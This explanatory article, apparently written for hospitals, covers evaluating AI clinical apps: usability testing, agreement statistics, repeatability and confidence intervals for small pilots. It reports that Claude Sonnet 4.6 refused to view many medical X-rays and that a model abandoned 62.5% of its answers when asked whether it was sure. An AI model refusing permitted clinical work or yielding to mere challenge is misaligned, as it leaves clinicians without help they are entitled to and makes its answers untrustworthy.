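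A SUS score applies to the whole product. TeleGlaukos includes an experimental AI assistant that can guide patients through the questionnaires, but respondents were mostly rating forms, reminders and messages. Jesus and colleagues did not analyse how often patients used the assistant or whether its answers were right, and they explicitly make no claim that it is effective. Other teams should be as careful, because the AI may have little to do with an "AI app" getting a high SUS score.

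Such studies often use two other questionnaires. The UMUX-LITE has only two statements, about whether the product does what the user needs and whether it is easy to use, so staff can answer it at the end of a shift. The NASA Task Load Index, which the Munich wound team used, has six items covering mental demands, physical demands, time pressure, effort, frustration, and how well people think they performed. An app can be easy to use and still add to a nurse's workload if it gives her more to do.

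### Formative and summative testing

IEC 62366-1, the international standard for medical device usability, distinguishes two stages of testing. Formative testing takes place while the design can still change. A few people try a mock-up or prototype, often thinking aloud, and the designers fix whatever confuses them. Slides from a US National Academies board give five to eight people per user group as a typical size for these tests. Summative testing uses the final design to demonstrate that the intended users can operate the device without serious use errors. The FDA calls this stage human factors validation testing.

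FDA's *Applying Human Factors and Usability Engineering to Medical Devices* and the 2015 edition of the IEC standard are some years old but still in use. The FDA document remains on the agency's website as final guidance, and *Usability of a Patch-Type Ultrasound System for Non-Invasive Hemodynamic Monitoring*, a study from April 2026, follows both. The guidance consists of recommendations to manufacturers and doesn't bind hospitals, but a hospital planning a pilot can use most of it.

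FDA recommends at least 15 people from each distinct group of users for a summative test. Groups are distinct if they do different tasks or have different expertise, as nurses and patients do. The maker's own employees should not take part. Participants should receive the training that ordinary users would get, with some time between training and testing because people forget. Participants then attempt every critical task under realistic conditions without help. Thinking aloud is not acceptable at this stage because staff don't work that way on a ward. The observer records errors and close calls, in which a user makes a mistake but catches it in time, and afterwards asks each participant how the problems arose.

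The 19 participants in the PainChek study were seven nurse assistants, four nurses, four physical therapists and four people from other professions. If those groups differ in how they use the app, none has close to 15 participants. Félix and colleagues acknowledge that nurse assistants made up a smaller share of their sample than of the care home workforce, and that this may have made the app look more usable than it is. The caregivers also voiced their thoughts throughout the test, so the study is better evidence about what to fix than about whether the app is ready.

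FDA wants the manufacturer to explain every serious use error and to show that no practical design change would prevent it. It does not ask for a pass mark. According to the National Academies slides, FDA would reject, for example, a target that 90% of first-time users program a drug pump in under five minutes. Some manufacturers had met such targets without explaining what happened to the people who failed.

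Oh and colleagues set a goal of 70% success on each task and report that the critical tasks met it. But at 73% success, six of the 22 nurses failed to confirm the severity of an alarm. By FDA's standard, those failures are a reason to change the display and test it again. The team also did not list setting the alarm limit as a critical task, even though the limit determines when the alarm goes off.

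Oh and colleagues expect training and experience to reduce the confusion over colours, and Félix and colleagues suggest more training on interrupted assessments. FDA ranks better design first, then safeguards such as warning screens. It ranks training among the weakest remedies because people forget it and it leaves the design flaw in place. One of the Portuguese caregivers suggested a design change, moving the button for saving an unfinished assessment next to the "Cancel" button, where people would see it.

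When developers skip formative testing, the design flaws it would have caught tend to show up later. *Enhancing the Usability of Patient Monitoring Devices in Intensive Care Units* describes a summative test of a patient monitor in which 23 nurses attempted 58 tasks. They succeeded 90% of the time overall, but only 82% with an early-warning function that the developers had added after the formative round. Most nurses found the patient's total warning score at the top of the screen but missed the message at the bottom. FDA regards a summative test as having become formative when it reveals design flaws that nobody had looked for earlier.

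Hospital pilots of AI apps often do neither kind of test. The Daejeon team, for example, asked its nurses how satisfied they were. To learn whether the nurses could use the app safely, the team could have listed the critical tasks in advance: opening the right patient's record, taking a photograph that shows the depth of the wound, retaking a blurred one, noticing when the app's confidence is low, correcting a wrong stage, and saving the result. It could then have defined success for each task and had an observer record the results during the same two weeks. Even then, errors may be more common after the study, because people in a clinical study usually get more training and supervision than ordinary staff, as FDA points out.

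### How many users it takes to see a problem

Suppose a design flaw trips up a proportion *p* of users. The chance that one randomly chosen user avoids it is 1 − *p*. If users are independent of one another, the chance that all *n* people in a test avoid it is (1 − *p*) multiplied by itself *n* times, or (1 − *p*)ⁿ. The chance that at least one of them runs into it is therefore:

1 − (1 − *p*)ⁿ

The popular advice to test with five users assumes a flaw that affects about 31% of people. The chance that all five avoid it is 0.69⁵, or about 16%, so the chance that at least one encounters it is about 84%. Five users are much less likely to reveal a rarer flaw.

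| Share of users affected | 5 users | 15 users | 50 users |
|---|---|---|---|
| 31% | 84% | over 99% | over 99% |
| 10% | 41% | 79% | 99% |
| 5% | 23% | 54% | 92% |
| 1% | 5% | 14% | 39% |

A test with 15 users has a slightly better than even chance of revealing a problem that affects one person in 20, and will usually miss one that affects one in 100. A test would need about 300 users to have a 95% chance of revealing the rarer problem. The test with ten nurses in Daejeon had a 40% chance of revealing a problem that affects one nurse in 20. If a hospital then gave the app to 400 nurses, about 20 would run into that problem.

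Félix and colleagues used this formula to plan their study. They assumed that each problem affects 10% of users and calculated that 18 people would give an 85% chance of finding it. But if a problem affects only 5% of users, 18 people give a 60% chance.

The formula also assumes that all users are equally likely to have trouble. FDA objects that real users differ in skill and experience, and that nobody knows *p* before the test. It bases its figure of 15 on a 2003 experiment by Faulkner, who had 60 people use one piece of software and then drew many smaller samples from the results. Samples of five found 86% of the known problems on average, but the worst found only 55%. Samples of 15 found 97% on average and 90% at worst. These results are reassuring about common problems but provide little evidence about rare ones, because the known problems included only those that at least one of the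 60 people met.

Adding users to a test won't reveal a problem if the test leaves out the situation that causes it. Félix and colleagues discovered the difficulty with interrupted assessments because they had made interruption one of the nine tasks. A test with 100 participants could have missed it if everyone had worked from start to finish without interruption. The patch-type ultrasound study used reports to FDA about problems with similar devices to identify such situations. A hospital could also look for them in its own incident reports before writing the task list.

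### Who is missing from the score

Usability scores cover only the people who got far enough with an app to rate it. *AsistIAM* (Díaz, Añorga and colleagues, 2026) studied an app that guides doctors in Colombia through the diagnosis and early treatment of heart attacks. Fifty-nine doctors at five hospitals took part, but the mean usability score of 6.18 out of 7 covers only 46 of them. Of the other 13, two had left their jobs and 11 had trouble downloading the app on Android phones.

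Those 11 doctors had trouble with the first task, installing the app, and leaving them out of the score removes some of the study's clearest evidence of a usability problem. The mean would have fallen from 6.18 to 5.76 if each of them had given the app a neutral 4, and to 5.18 if each had given it the lowest possible mark. No one can know what they would have answered, so it is better to report that 11 of the 57 doctors who stayed in their posts, or 19%, had trouble installing the app on their phones. Díaz and colleagues do publish these numbers, so readers can make this correction. A hospital that saw only the mean score would not learn that it might need to help about one doctor in five with installation.

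The mean SUS score of 75.3 for the WoundAIssist prototype comes from eight of the 13 patients who agreed to take part. Two withdrew after watching the introductory video, one because there was too much information to absorb. Borst and colleagues then excluded three of the remaining 11 from the SUS result, two because they had skipped a statement or ticked several answers and one because the answers contradicted each other. Excluding unusable forms is reasonable, but patients who struggle with a ten-item questionnaire may well be the same ones who struggle with an app.

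Surveys also miss people who don't reply. Of the 30 patients in the group, 18 rated TeleGlaukos, even though the team had reminded those who hadn't answered. The other 12 may have been busy, or they may have given up on the platform. A pilot should report how many people were invited, started, finished and gave a rating, and why people were lost at each stage.

### Users' opinions of the AI's accuracy

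Some questionnaires include a question about the AI's accuracy. *AI-enhanced rapid diagnostic testing platform for mass opisthorchiasis screening* (Junsawang, Techasen and colleagues, 2025) describes an app that reads a urine test for liver fluke, a parasite that is common in northeastern Thailand and can lead to bile duct cancer. A health worker photographs the test strip, and the AI grades the coloured line from 0 (no infection) to 4. Seventeen users rated the app 4.76 out of 5 for ease of use and 3.88 for the AI's accuracy, the lowest of its five ratings.

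The team also measured the AI's accuracy on 1,724 images kept out of training. The AI was right about whether a person was infected 95% of the time, and it gave the correct grade 66% of the time. No one could have worked out either figure from the users' rating of 3.88, which doesn't separate the two tasks. The users were also probably rating an earlier version, because the survey took place in February 2024 and the team kept collecting training and test images until June.

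Even with the right version in front of them, users can only compare the AI's answer with their own. In the same survey, health workers rated the colour chart for grading the strips by eye 3.50 out of 5, the lowest rating for any part of the test kit. People who find the grades hard to tell apart cannot easily judge whether the AI has chosen the right one. The same applies to nurses who stage pressure injuries by eye. A nurse who mistakes a Stage 3 wound for Stage 2 will be pleased with an app that shows Stage 2 and may think an app unreliable if it correctly shows Stage 3.

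A good usability score is still evidence that the people who answered found the app tolerable and would probably keep using it. It is reasonable to require such a score before paying for a larger study. Teams can also use the scores to compare two versions of an app with similar users. A low score is often more informative than a high one, since staff tend to avoid software they dislike even when it is accurate.

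None of the ten SUS statements is about whether the product's answers are correct, so an app can score well even if it makes errors. MedQuest had one of the highest SUS scores of the apps described here, and its language model gave the same severity rating as the clinicians 80.6% of the time. But when the clinicians rated a patient's difficulty as a "complete problem", the most severe level, the model gave the same rating in only 3 of 57 cases and the level below in 52.

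## Measuring whether the app gives consistent answers

Papers on medical apps use "reliability" for several properties. Sheng and colleagues, for example, use "intra-rater reliability" for agreement between repeated photographs of a wound on the same phone, and "inter-rater reliability" for agreement between the app's wound measurements and a nurse's. Their "classification consistency" for each stage is the share of wounds that the app staged correctly, which most readers would call accuracy. The table separates five questions that such papers often mix.

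| Question | How to test it | What can change the result |
|---|---|---|
| Does the same image get the same answer? | Submit one file twice | Randomness in the model, a software update |
| Does the same wound get the same answer? | Have the same nurse take a second photograph with the same phone | Angle, distance, light, focus |
| Does the answer depend on the nurse or the phone? | Change one of them | Technique, camera, the phone's own image processing |
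| Does the app agree with experts? | Compare its answers with a specialist's | Mistakes by the app, the specialist or both |
| Does the app give an answer at all? | Count crashes, rejected images and blank results | Poor photographs, lost connections, refusals |

Strictly speaking, repeatability covers only repeated measurements under the same conditions. When the conditions change, the usual term is reproducibility, and *A statistical framework for evaluating the repeatability and reproducibility* makes the same distinction for language models in medicine. Agreement with experts is a separate matter, as Yang, Meng and Shen (2026) point out in *Separating LLM repeatability from expert concordance in radiomics quality assessment*. Their letter responds to a study that compared ChatGPT's ratings of research papers with experts' ratings. They argue that the study did not establish how much ChatGPT's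 ratings would vary from one run to the next.

### A repeat-photograph test

Sheng and colleagues photographed each wound three times with the same phone and compared the app's measurements of length, width and area. They published no figure for how often the stage stayed the same. A pilot could find out as follows:

1. Recruit about 50 patients with one wound each. Include every stage and some wounds that are hard to stage.
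2. During one dressing change, have two nurses photograph the wound with two phones, taking two photographs with each. This gives eight photographs per wound and 400 in all.
3. Have the nurse lower the phone and line up the shot again each time, and vary the order of nurses and phones at random.
4. Hide the app's answers until the session is over, so that nobody retakes a photograph because the stage looked wrong.
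5. Keep every photograph, including the blurred ones, and submit each file to the app twice.

If the same file is submitted twice and gets different answers, the cause must be the software. Two photographs by the same nurse with the same phone add the effects of framing and light. Comparing the two nurses' photographs from the same phone adds differences in technique, and comparing one nurse's photographs from the two phones adds differences between the devices. Suppose the app gives the same stage in 96% of pairs from one nurse and one phone, but in only 84% of pairs from different phones. The hospital might then allow only one model of phone. If the drop appeared between nurses instead, the hospital might first try more training in photography.

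Fifty wounds is a compromise between precision and effort. If the app gave both photographs the same stage for 45 of the 50, the confidence interval around that 90% would run from 78% to 97%. Taking 40 photographs of each of ten wounds would also produce 400, but the team would learn about only ten wounds. The team should take all eight photographs of a wound during one dressing change because wounds change from day to day. If eight are too many for a very sick patient, the team could leave out the second phone, but it would then learn nothing from that patient about differences between phones.

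*A Smartphone-Based Platform Assisted by Artificial Intelligence* (Bermejo-Peláez, Marcos-Mencía and colleagues, 2022) found no significant difference in performance across 11 phone models running an app that reads Covid-19 rapid tests. That is encouraging, but similar overall accuracy is not enough to show that the app gives consistent answers, because two phones that are each right on 90% of images can disagree on up to 20% of them if their errors fall on different images.

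Choosing the best photograph also hides how much an app's answers vary from one photograph to another. For *Variability in Nurses' Assessments and Concordance of Multimodal Generative AI Models*, González-García, Villacorta Dos Reis and colleagues (2026) took three photographs of each of 30 wounds with one phone, and the team voted on which to keep. This suited their purpose of comparing nurses and AI models on identical images, but staff on a ward don't vote on which photograph to use.

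### Percentage agreement and kappa

For answers that fall into categories, the simplest statistic is percentage agreement, the share of cases in which two answers match. But two raters can agree often just because one answer is much more common than the other. For example, if two raters judge whether each of 100 images shows a severe wound and both rarely answer yes, they will agree on most images even if they never agree on which wounds are severe.

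| | Rater B: severe | Rater B: not severe |
|---|---|---|
| **Rater A: severe** | 2 | 4 |
| **Rater A: not severe** | 4 | 90 |

They agree on 92 images, or 92%. But each rater called only 6 images severe, and two people who handed out 6 "severe" labels at random would also agree most of the time. Both would say "severe" for 0.06 × 0.06 = 0.36% of images and "not severe" for 0.94 × 0.94 = 88.36%, a total of 88.72%. Cohen's kappa measures how far the raters got beyond this chance level, as a share of the distance they could have gone:

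kappa = (observed agreement − chance agreement) ÷ (1 − chance agreement)

Kappa here is (0.92 − 0.8872) ÷ (1 − 0.8872), or about 0.29. A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means no more agreement than expected by chance. If the raters had agreed on 46 severe and 46 other images, with the same eight disagreements, they would still have agreed on 92% of images, but kappa would be 0.84.

The low kappa reflects a real problem, since the two raters agreed on only 2 of the 10 images that at least one of them called severe. A trial of pressure-relieving mattresses had a similar problem. *Pressure Relieving Support Surfaces* reports that an independent assessor and a research nurse agreed on 94.6% of 166 skin assessments. But the assessor found only 12 pressure injuries of Category 2 or worse, and the nurse had rated 5 of them lower.

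Kappa can also make a good result look bad. *AI in Hand and Wrist Radiography* (Güler, Kraus and colleagues, 2026) tested five AI models on 50 X-rays of broken wrists, running each image through each model five times. Gemini 3.1 Pro recognised the fracture in 249 of its 250 readings, yet its Fleiss' kappa, the version used for more than two raters or runs, was close to zero. Kappa measures agreement beyond what would be expected by chance. Because every image showed a fracture and nearly every answer was "yes", the agreement expected by chance was already almost perfect, so the model's consistency added almost nothing to its score.

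Some researchers correct for this with a prevalence-adjusted kappa. In *Evaluating Pressure Ulcer Risk With PURPOSE T in Acute Care*, registered and assistant nurses agreed on whether a patient was at risk in 86.6% of assessments, with a kappa of 0.69 and an adjusted kappa of 0.73. With two categories, the adjusted figure is twice the percentage agreement minus one. In the example above it would be 0.84, which would again hide the disagreement over severe wounds. Publishing the whole table with both the percentage and kappa is safer.

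The adjectives used to describe kappa values can also mislead. On one common scale, 0.29 is "fair" and anything from 0.61 to 0.80 is "substantial". These labels are conventions and do not reflect how a disagreement would affect a patient.

### Weighted kappa for ordered stages

Ordinary kappa penalizes a disagreement between Stages 1 and 4 no more than one between Stages 1 and 2. Weighted kappa penalizes larger disagreements more. It equals 1 minus the ratio of the total penalty to the penalty expected by chance. Linear weights penalize a two-stage disagreement twice as much as a one-stage disagreement, and quadratic weights penalize it four times as much.

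In Sheng and colleagues' table comparing the app's answers with specialists' answers, kappa changes with the choice of weights. The app staged 42 of the 52 photographs correctly, 7 one stage off and 3 two stages off. The linear penalty is 7 × 1 + 3 × 2 = 13, compared with 64.5 expected by chance, so kappa is 0.80. The quadratic penalty is 7 × 1 + 3 × 4 = 19, compared with 128 expected by chance, so kappa is 0.85. Without weights, kappa is 0.74. Researchers who report a weighted kappa therefore have to state which weights they used.

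The published kappa values are 0.769 for the iPhone version, 0.821 for the Android version and 0.872 between the two specialists. The paper describes all three as weighted, but they are probably unweighted, because unweighted kappa gives these values for 43, 45 and 47 matches out of 52 when the four stages are equally common.

Weighted kappa also counts confusing stages 2 and 3 as a minor error because they are adjacent, even though their treatments differ. A team can choose weights that reflect differences in treatment, as long as it does so before seeing the results.

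### Wound area: the intraclass correlation and Bland-Altman limits

Kappa doesn't suit measurements such as wound area, where two readings are almost never identical. The usual statistic is the intraclass correlation (ICC), the share of all the variation in the measurements that comes from real differences between wounds:

ICC = variance between wounds ÷ (variance between wounds + variance from measurement error)

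Sheng and colleagues report an ICC of 0.975, which they class as excellent, for area measured from three photographs of the same wound on an Android phone. The areas had a standard deviation of about 2.4 square centimetres, so the measurement error has a standard deviation of about 2.4 × √(1 − 0.975), or 0.38. Two photographs of one wound would usually agree to within about 1 square centimetre (1.96 × √2 × 0.38). The average wound measured less than 6 square centimetres, so two photographs could differ by almost a fifth of the average area despite the excellent ICC.

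The ICC also depends on which wounds are in the study. If the areas had a standard deviation of 1 instead of 2.4, the same error would give an ICC of about 0.86. So an app can seem more reliable in a hospital with a wide range of wound sizes without measuring any of them better. The result also depends on which version of the ICC is used. The "consistency" version is not affected by a constant difference, so an app that always measured 1 square centimetre too little could score a perfect 1. Sheng and colleagues used the "absolute agreement" version, which is lowered by such a difference.

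Bland-Altman limits are more useful to a nurse because they are in the same units as the measurement. For each wound, the researchers subtract the nurse's measurement from the app's. The mean difference shows whether the app tends to measure high or low. The limits are 1.96 standard deviations above and below that mean, and about 95% of the differences should fall between them. The researchers also plot each difference against the size of the wound, because errors often grow with size.

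Sheng and colleagues did not report these limits, but their other figures allow an estimate. The iPhone version averaged 5.74 square centimetres and the nurse 6.09, with an ICC of 0.900. With the published standard deviations, these figures imply limits of roughly −2.5 to +1.8 square centimetres. For a wound that the nurse measured at 6.1 square centimetres, the app might show anything from 3.6 to 7.9. Staff track healing by the change in area, so if a nurse measured one week and the app the next, an unchanged wound could seem to have shrunk by more than a third.

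An ordinary correlation shows only whether two sets of scores rise and fall together, so it can't replace a measure of agreement. In *Multimodal Large Language Models Rate Wetlab Suturing Repeatably*, AI models scored ten photographs of practice stitches. GPT-5.5's overall scores had a correlation of 0.79 with an expert's, but GPT-5.5 scored the stitches 0.73 points lower on average, with limits of agreement from −2.20 to +0.74.

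### When one expert is the reference

Experts don't always agree on the stage of a pressure injury. In *Research on real-time detection and staging technology for pressure injuries* (Guo, Cao and colleagues, 2026), three experienced wound nurses in Taiyuan, China, assigned stages to photographs before discussing them. In *Convolutional Neural Network Models for Visual Classification of Pressure Ulcer Stages*, five wound therapists assigned stages to reference pictures from the website of the US body that defines the stages. The mattress trial compared blinded experts who saw only photographs with staff who had examined the patient.

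| Study | Raters | Cases | Agreement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sheng and colleagues | Two specialists | 52 photographs | kappa 0.87 |
| Guo and colleagues | Three wound nurses | 507 photographs | Fleiss' kappa 0.73 |
| *Convolutional Neural Network Models for Visual Classification of Pressure Ulcer Stages* | Five wound therapists | 30 reference pictures | Fleiss' kappa 0.86 |
| *Pressure Relieving Support Surfaces* | Photograph reviewers and bedside assessors | 532 assessments | 87.8%, kappa 0.82 |

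These are good results, but the therapists still often disagreed about individual wounds. When the five therapists staged the first ten reference pictures, they all gave the same answer for only five. For each of the other five, one therapist disagreed with the rest. In one case, four therapists placed a wound at Stage 1 and the fifth called it unstageable.

An expert's inconsistency limits how often any app can agree with her. Suppose a specialist stages 100 wounds from photographs, and 20 are so close to the border between two stages that she is equally likely to choose either. If she staged them all again a month later, she would repeat her first answer for the 80 clear wounds and about half of the others, or about 90 in total. An app that staged every clear wound correctly would also match her on about 90, because nothing in the photographs predicts which stage she will choose for the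 other 20.

Agreement can also be misleadingly high. If one specialist labels both the training photographs and the test photographs, the app may learn her mistakes and be marked correct for repeating them. Judging from photographs alone can have the same effect, and the mattress trial gives an idea of the scale. Of the 258 pressure injuries that bedside staff recorded as Category 2 or worse, the photograph reviewers placed 38 in a lower category and couldn't judge another 7.

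A team with only one expert should at least have her repeat some of the work. In *Diagnostic performance of multimodal large language models in detecting pulp stones*, a study of calcified lumps inside teeth, de Araujo, Cavassin and colleagues (2026) had their specialist read all the X-rays again after two weeks, and she gave exactly the same answers. Her consistency rules out careless or arbitrary labelling, but a second specialist might still have disagreed with her throughout. Jang and colleagues, who relied on one specialist for the Daejeon pilot, recommend that future studies use several experts and publish a measure of their agreement.

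### Images and answers that go missing

An app's score also depends on which cases the researchers count. Guo and colleagues started with 1,024 photographs that nurses had taken in intensive care and removed those with poor resolution, bad lighting or cluttered backgrounds, which left 507. Their model then staged 90 of 93 test photographs correctly, or 96.8%. This score measures the model's accuracy on the better-quality half of the photographs. If the model did equally well on all 507 and gave no usable answer for the rest, it would have staged only 48% of the original 1,024 correctly.

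Leaving out low-confidence answers has a similar effect. On Jang and colleagues' stored photographs, every answer the app gave with at least 74% confidence was correct. A paper that counted only those answers could report 100% accuracy.

The cases missing from a study's results are often the difficult ones. In *Performance of Multimodal Large Language Models in Detection and Position Assessment*, Güzel, Özenbaş and Saravi (2026) gave three AI models 5,000 chest X-rays and asked them to find tubes and catheters. For 187 of the images, at least one model failed to process the image, and the team left these out of the main results. Most of Claude Sonnet 4.6's failures were refusals to look at a medical image. The team reports that failures rose from 2.4% of X-rays with one device to 9.3% of those with four, and that the models were also less accurate on images with several devices. They warn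 that their results may be slightly too favourable.

A pilot should account for every wound that a nurse tried to photograph. Suppose there are 100. Eight never produce a usable photograph, the app withholds a low-confidence answer for 12, and it stages 72 of the other 80 correctly. The report should state that the app answered for 80% of wounds, that 90% of those answers were correct, and that it correctly staged 72% of all wounds. It should also give the stages of the 20 wounds without an answer and the number of photographs that nurses had to retake. An app that withholds an answer may be safer than one that guesses, so the report should list withheld answers separately instead of counting them as errors. In the repeat-photograph test, a wound that gets "Stage 3" from one photograph and no answer from the next should count as a disagreement.

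### Repeated runs of general multimodal models

The wound apps described so far use models built for one task. Once trained, such a model normally gives an identical file an identical answer, even when that answer is wrong. Akar, Kokulu and Sert (2026), in *ECG-based detection of occlusion myocardial infarction*, tested a model of this kind, Queen of Hearts, which looks for blocked heart arteries in pictures of heart tracings. They submitted each of 36 tracings only once because the output never varies. The model missed one of 24 blockages and raised 4 false alarms. Resubmitting the tracings would have produced the same five mistakes.

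General multimodal models, such as those behind ChatGPT, Gemini and Claude, accept images and choose the words of their answers partly at random, so the same photograph can get a different diagnosis on another day. Several teams measured this in 2026 by submitting each image repeatedly, in separate sessions or runs.

| Study | Task | Runs | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| de Araujo and colleagues | Calcified lumps in teeth, 64 images | 6 | All six answers identical for 62.5% of images (GPT-5) and 37.5% (Gemini 2.5 Flash) |
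| Güler and colleagues | Whether a wrist fracture reaches the joint, 50 cases | 5 | kappa from 0.08 (Grok 4.1) to 0.78 (Claude Opus 4.6) |
| Akar and colleagues | Blocked heart artery, 36 tracings | 5 | kappa from 0.24 to 0.49 (Gemini 3 Pro and ChatGPT 5.2) |
| Güzel and colleagues | Feeding tube on a chest X-ray, 50 images | 3 | kappa 0.20 (GPT-4o), 0.38 (Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite), 0.79 (Claude Sonnet 4.6) |

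The differences between models are large, and most of these models already have successors, so a hospital would have to test the version and settings it plans to use. Developers can reduce the randomness by setting a parameter called temperature to zero, but this doesn't remove it completely. In *Conviction Without Evidence* (2026), Felizzi, Causio and colleagues ran a model twice at temperature zero on 60 exam questions with medical images, and it gave the same answer to 57. Each repeat also needs a new session, because earlier messages can affect the answer. When the team asked the model in the same conversation whether it was sure, it changed 62.5% of its answers at the first challenge.

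Claude Opus 4.6 was the most repeatable model in the wrist study, with a kappa of 0.78 on whether the fracture reached the joint, but its answers to that question were right only 52.4% of the time. Giving the more common answer for every case would have been right 62% of the time.

A model may give consistent answers because it makes little use of the image. Sadanandan and Behzadan (2026), in *PSF-Med*, reworded questions about chest X-rays without changing their meaning, and nine models changed their answers in 3% to 37% of cases. Some of the steadiest models gave the same answers without the X-ray. Gurram, Challagulla and colleagues (2026), in *Answers of vision-language models persist after lesions are erased from medical images*, digitally erased the polyp, tumour or other finding from 219 images. They then asked nine commercial models, including Gemini 4 Argon, Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6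 Astra, whether the finding was there. The models still reported it on 41% to 62% of the images. Some erasures may have left traces, but on 20 images where specialists accepted that the finding was gone, the models still reported it 43% of the time. A repeatability test should therefore include images without the condition, such as photographs of healthy skin.

Running a model several times and taking the most common answer can remove some random variation, but it can't correct a mistake the model makes nearly every time. *Confidence Measurement Metrics in Multimodal Large Language Models for Ultrasound-Based Radiology Cases* tested this on 94 cases. Taking the most common answer from ten runs raised Claude 4.5 Sonnet's correct diagnoses from 46 to 52. Gemini 3 Pro had 70 correct on the first run and 68 when the most common answer was taken from twenty runs.

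## Calculating what a small sample can show

A hospital reading a pilot report mostly wants to know how the app would perform on other patients. The Daejeon app matched the specialist's stage for 40 of 46 wounds, but another 46 wounds from the same intensive care unit could easily have given 37 matches or 43. A few short calculations, which a reader can do with a calculator or spreadsheet, show how far such a result may be from the app's true performance.

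### Forty correct answers out of 46

Jang and colleagues' app got 40 of 46 wounds right, an accuracy of 87%, for which they give a confidence interval of 73.7% to 95.1%. We can find these limits by trying different values for the app's true accuracy. If it were 73.7%, the app would get 40 or more wounds right only 2.5% of the time. If it were 95.1%, the app would get 40 or fewer right only 2.5% of the time. Any value outside that range makes the actual result even less likely. In a spreadsheet, BETA.INV(0.025, 40, 7) returns the lower limit, using the number of right answers and the number of wrong answers plus one. BETA.INV(0.975, 41, 6) returns the upper limit, with the one added to the right answers instead.

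Many papers use a shortcut instead, where *p* is the observed share and *n* the number of cases:

*p* ± 1.96 × √(*p*(1 − *p*) ÷ *n*)

For 40 out of 46, this gives 77.2% to 96.7%. The shortcut works well for large samples, but here its lower limit is too high because it puts both limits the same distance from 87%, although there is much more room below that figure than above it.

Whether the interval is narrow enough depends on the decision. In a hospital that stages 1,000 wounds a year, an app at the top of the interval would get about 50 wrong and an app at the bottom about 260. The pilot would be good evidence that the app met a requirement, set beforehand, of at least 70% accuracy, but it couldn't establish whether the app met a requirement of 80%.

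Halving the interval's width takes about four times as many cases. With 160 correct answers out of 184, also 87%, the interval would run from about 81% to just over 91%. The calculation accounts only for chance in which wounds were included, not for any staging errors by the specialist.

### No critical errors in 46 cases

The same reasoning applies when a team observes no errors at all. Suppose the app makes a critical error on a proportion *p* of wounds. As with design flaws in a usability test, the chance of getting through *n* wounds without one is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. We then look for the error rate at which a clean record would happen only 5% of the time:

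(1 − *p*)ⁿ = 0.05, so *p* = 1 − 0.05^(1/*n*)

For 46 wounds, 0.05^(1/46) is 0.937, so *p* is 6.3%. This is a one-sided 95% bound, meaning that the entire 5% risk of being wrong is the risk of underestimating the error rate. The pilot makes error rates above 6.3% implausible but does not rule out lower ones.

An approximation is easier to remember. The natural logarithm of 0.05 is very close to −3, and for small *p* the logarithm of 1 − *p* is close to −*p*, so taking logarithms of both sides gives *n* × *p* ≈ 3, or *p* ≈ 3/*n*. *Missing data as data* credits this "rule of three" to Hanley and Lippman-Hand, and *Systematic reviews of adverse effects* recommends it for samples of more than 30.

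| Cases without an error | Upper bound on the true rate | Rule of three |
|---|---|---|
| 12 | 22.1% | 25.0% |
| 46 | 6.3% | 6.5% |
| 100 | 3.0% | 3.0% |
| 299 | 1.0% | 1.0% |
| 2,995 | 0.1% | 0.1% |

Ruling out an error rate of 1% therefore takes 299 cases without an error, and ruling out 0.1% takes 2,995. If one error occurs, the team needs 473 cases to rule out 1%. An app that made a critical error on 1% of wounds would have a 63% chance of completing a 46-wound pilot without one. In the hospital with 1,000 wounds a year, the same app would make about ten critical errors a year.

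Readers should check which bound a paper reports. *Early clinical experience with a novel automated fecal management system*, a 2026 study of a device for bowel incontinence, calls its 3/*n* limit two-sided, but 3/*n* is the one-sided limit. The study is otherwise a good model, because it warns that its limits "do not establish that the true event rate equals zero". For 46 cases, the two-sided 95% limit is 7.7%. The full formula also lets teams choose a confidence level other than 95%, which *Statistical design considerations for pilot studies transitioning therapies* counts as an advantage over the rule of three. For 46 cases, the one-sided bound falls to 4.9% at 90% confidence and rises to 9.5% at 99%. A team should choose the confidence level before it sees the results.

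The formula also assumes that the team would have noticed any error. *Systematic reviews of adverse effects* advises anyone reading a report of zero events to ask how thoroughly the researchers looked, how many patients they studied and for how long. The Daejeon pilot lasted two weeks, and the team would have missed any case where the app and the specialist made the same error.

### Counting only the cases that could go wrong

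The 6.3% bound assumes that a critical error was possible for all 46 wounds, but only the Stage 3 and Stage 4 wounds could be placed two or more stages too low. Jang and colleagues don't report how many of those there were.

If there were 12 deep wounds, the upper bound on the rate of critical errors among them is 22%. If there were about 15, as the mix of wounds in the training photographs suggests, the upper bound is 18%. At that mix, a team would need about 920 wounds, 299 of them deep, to rule out a 1% rate of critical errors among deep wounds.

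A ward manager estimating the total number of critical errors can use 6.3% of all wounds as a fair upper limit, as long as the ward's patients resemble those in the pilot. Both 22% of the 12 deep wounds and 6.3% of all 46 wounds come to just under three. But a patient with a Stage 4 wound, or a hospital that treats more deep wounds than Daejeon did, needs the 22% figure.

The stored photographs add a little evidence. The chosen model correctly staged 57 of the 58 Stage 3 wounds in the images that the team used to compare models, and called the other one Stage 2. It called none Stage 1, which puts the upper bound for that error at 5%. This bound is probably too low, because the team picked the model for its performance on those same images.

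The same question applies to any count of zero. If a team reports that an app for chest X-rays "missed no collapsed lungs", readers need to know how many patients had a collapsed lung. If the team reports that no nurse followed a wrong answer, readers need to know how many wrong answers the nurses saw.

### Twenty melanomas out of 21

Even a fairly large study of a rare condition may contain few informative cases. *Evaluation of an artificial intelligence-based decision support* (Papachristou, Söderholm and colleagues, British Journal of Dermatology, 2024) tested Dermalyser, a phone app that looks for melanoma, a serious skin cancer, at 36 primary care centres in Sweden. Doctors photographed 253 suspicious lesions on 228 patients through a magnifying lens. Each doctor decided what to do about a lesion before using the app and was not allowed to act on its answer. All the lesions went on to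 surgical removal or a specialist.

Twenty-one of the lesions were melanomas, eleven invasive and ten in situ, a very early form that has not yet grown into the deeper skin. The app flagged 20 of the 21, a sensitivity of 95.2%, with an interval of about 76% to 99.9%. It may therefore miss anywhere from almost none to nearly a quarter of melanomas. This study had more than five times as many cases as the Daejeon pilot, but the interval is slightly wider because the 232 harmless lesions don't count toward sensitivity.

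With so few melanomas, a single missed case can change the sensitivity estimate considerably. Munz (2024), in *AI-Based Smartphone App Proves Reliable in Diagnosis of Melanoma*, writes that the app missed two in situ melanomas, but the breakdown of results in OncLive's *AI Support Tool Demonstrates Detection Utility for Melanoma at Primary Care Practices* shows only one missed melanoma. If the app missed two, its sensitivity would be 90.5%, with a confidence interval of about 70% to 99%.

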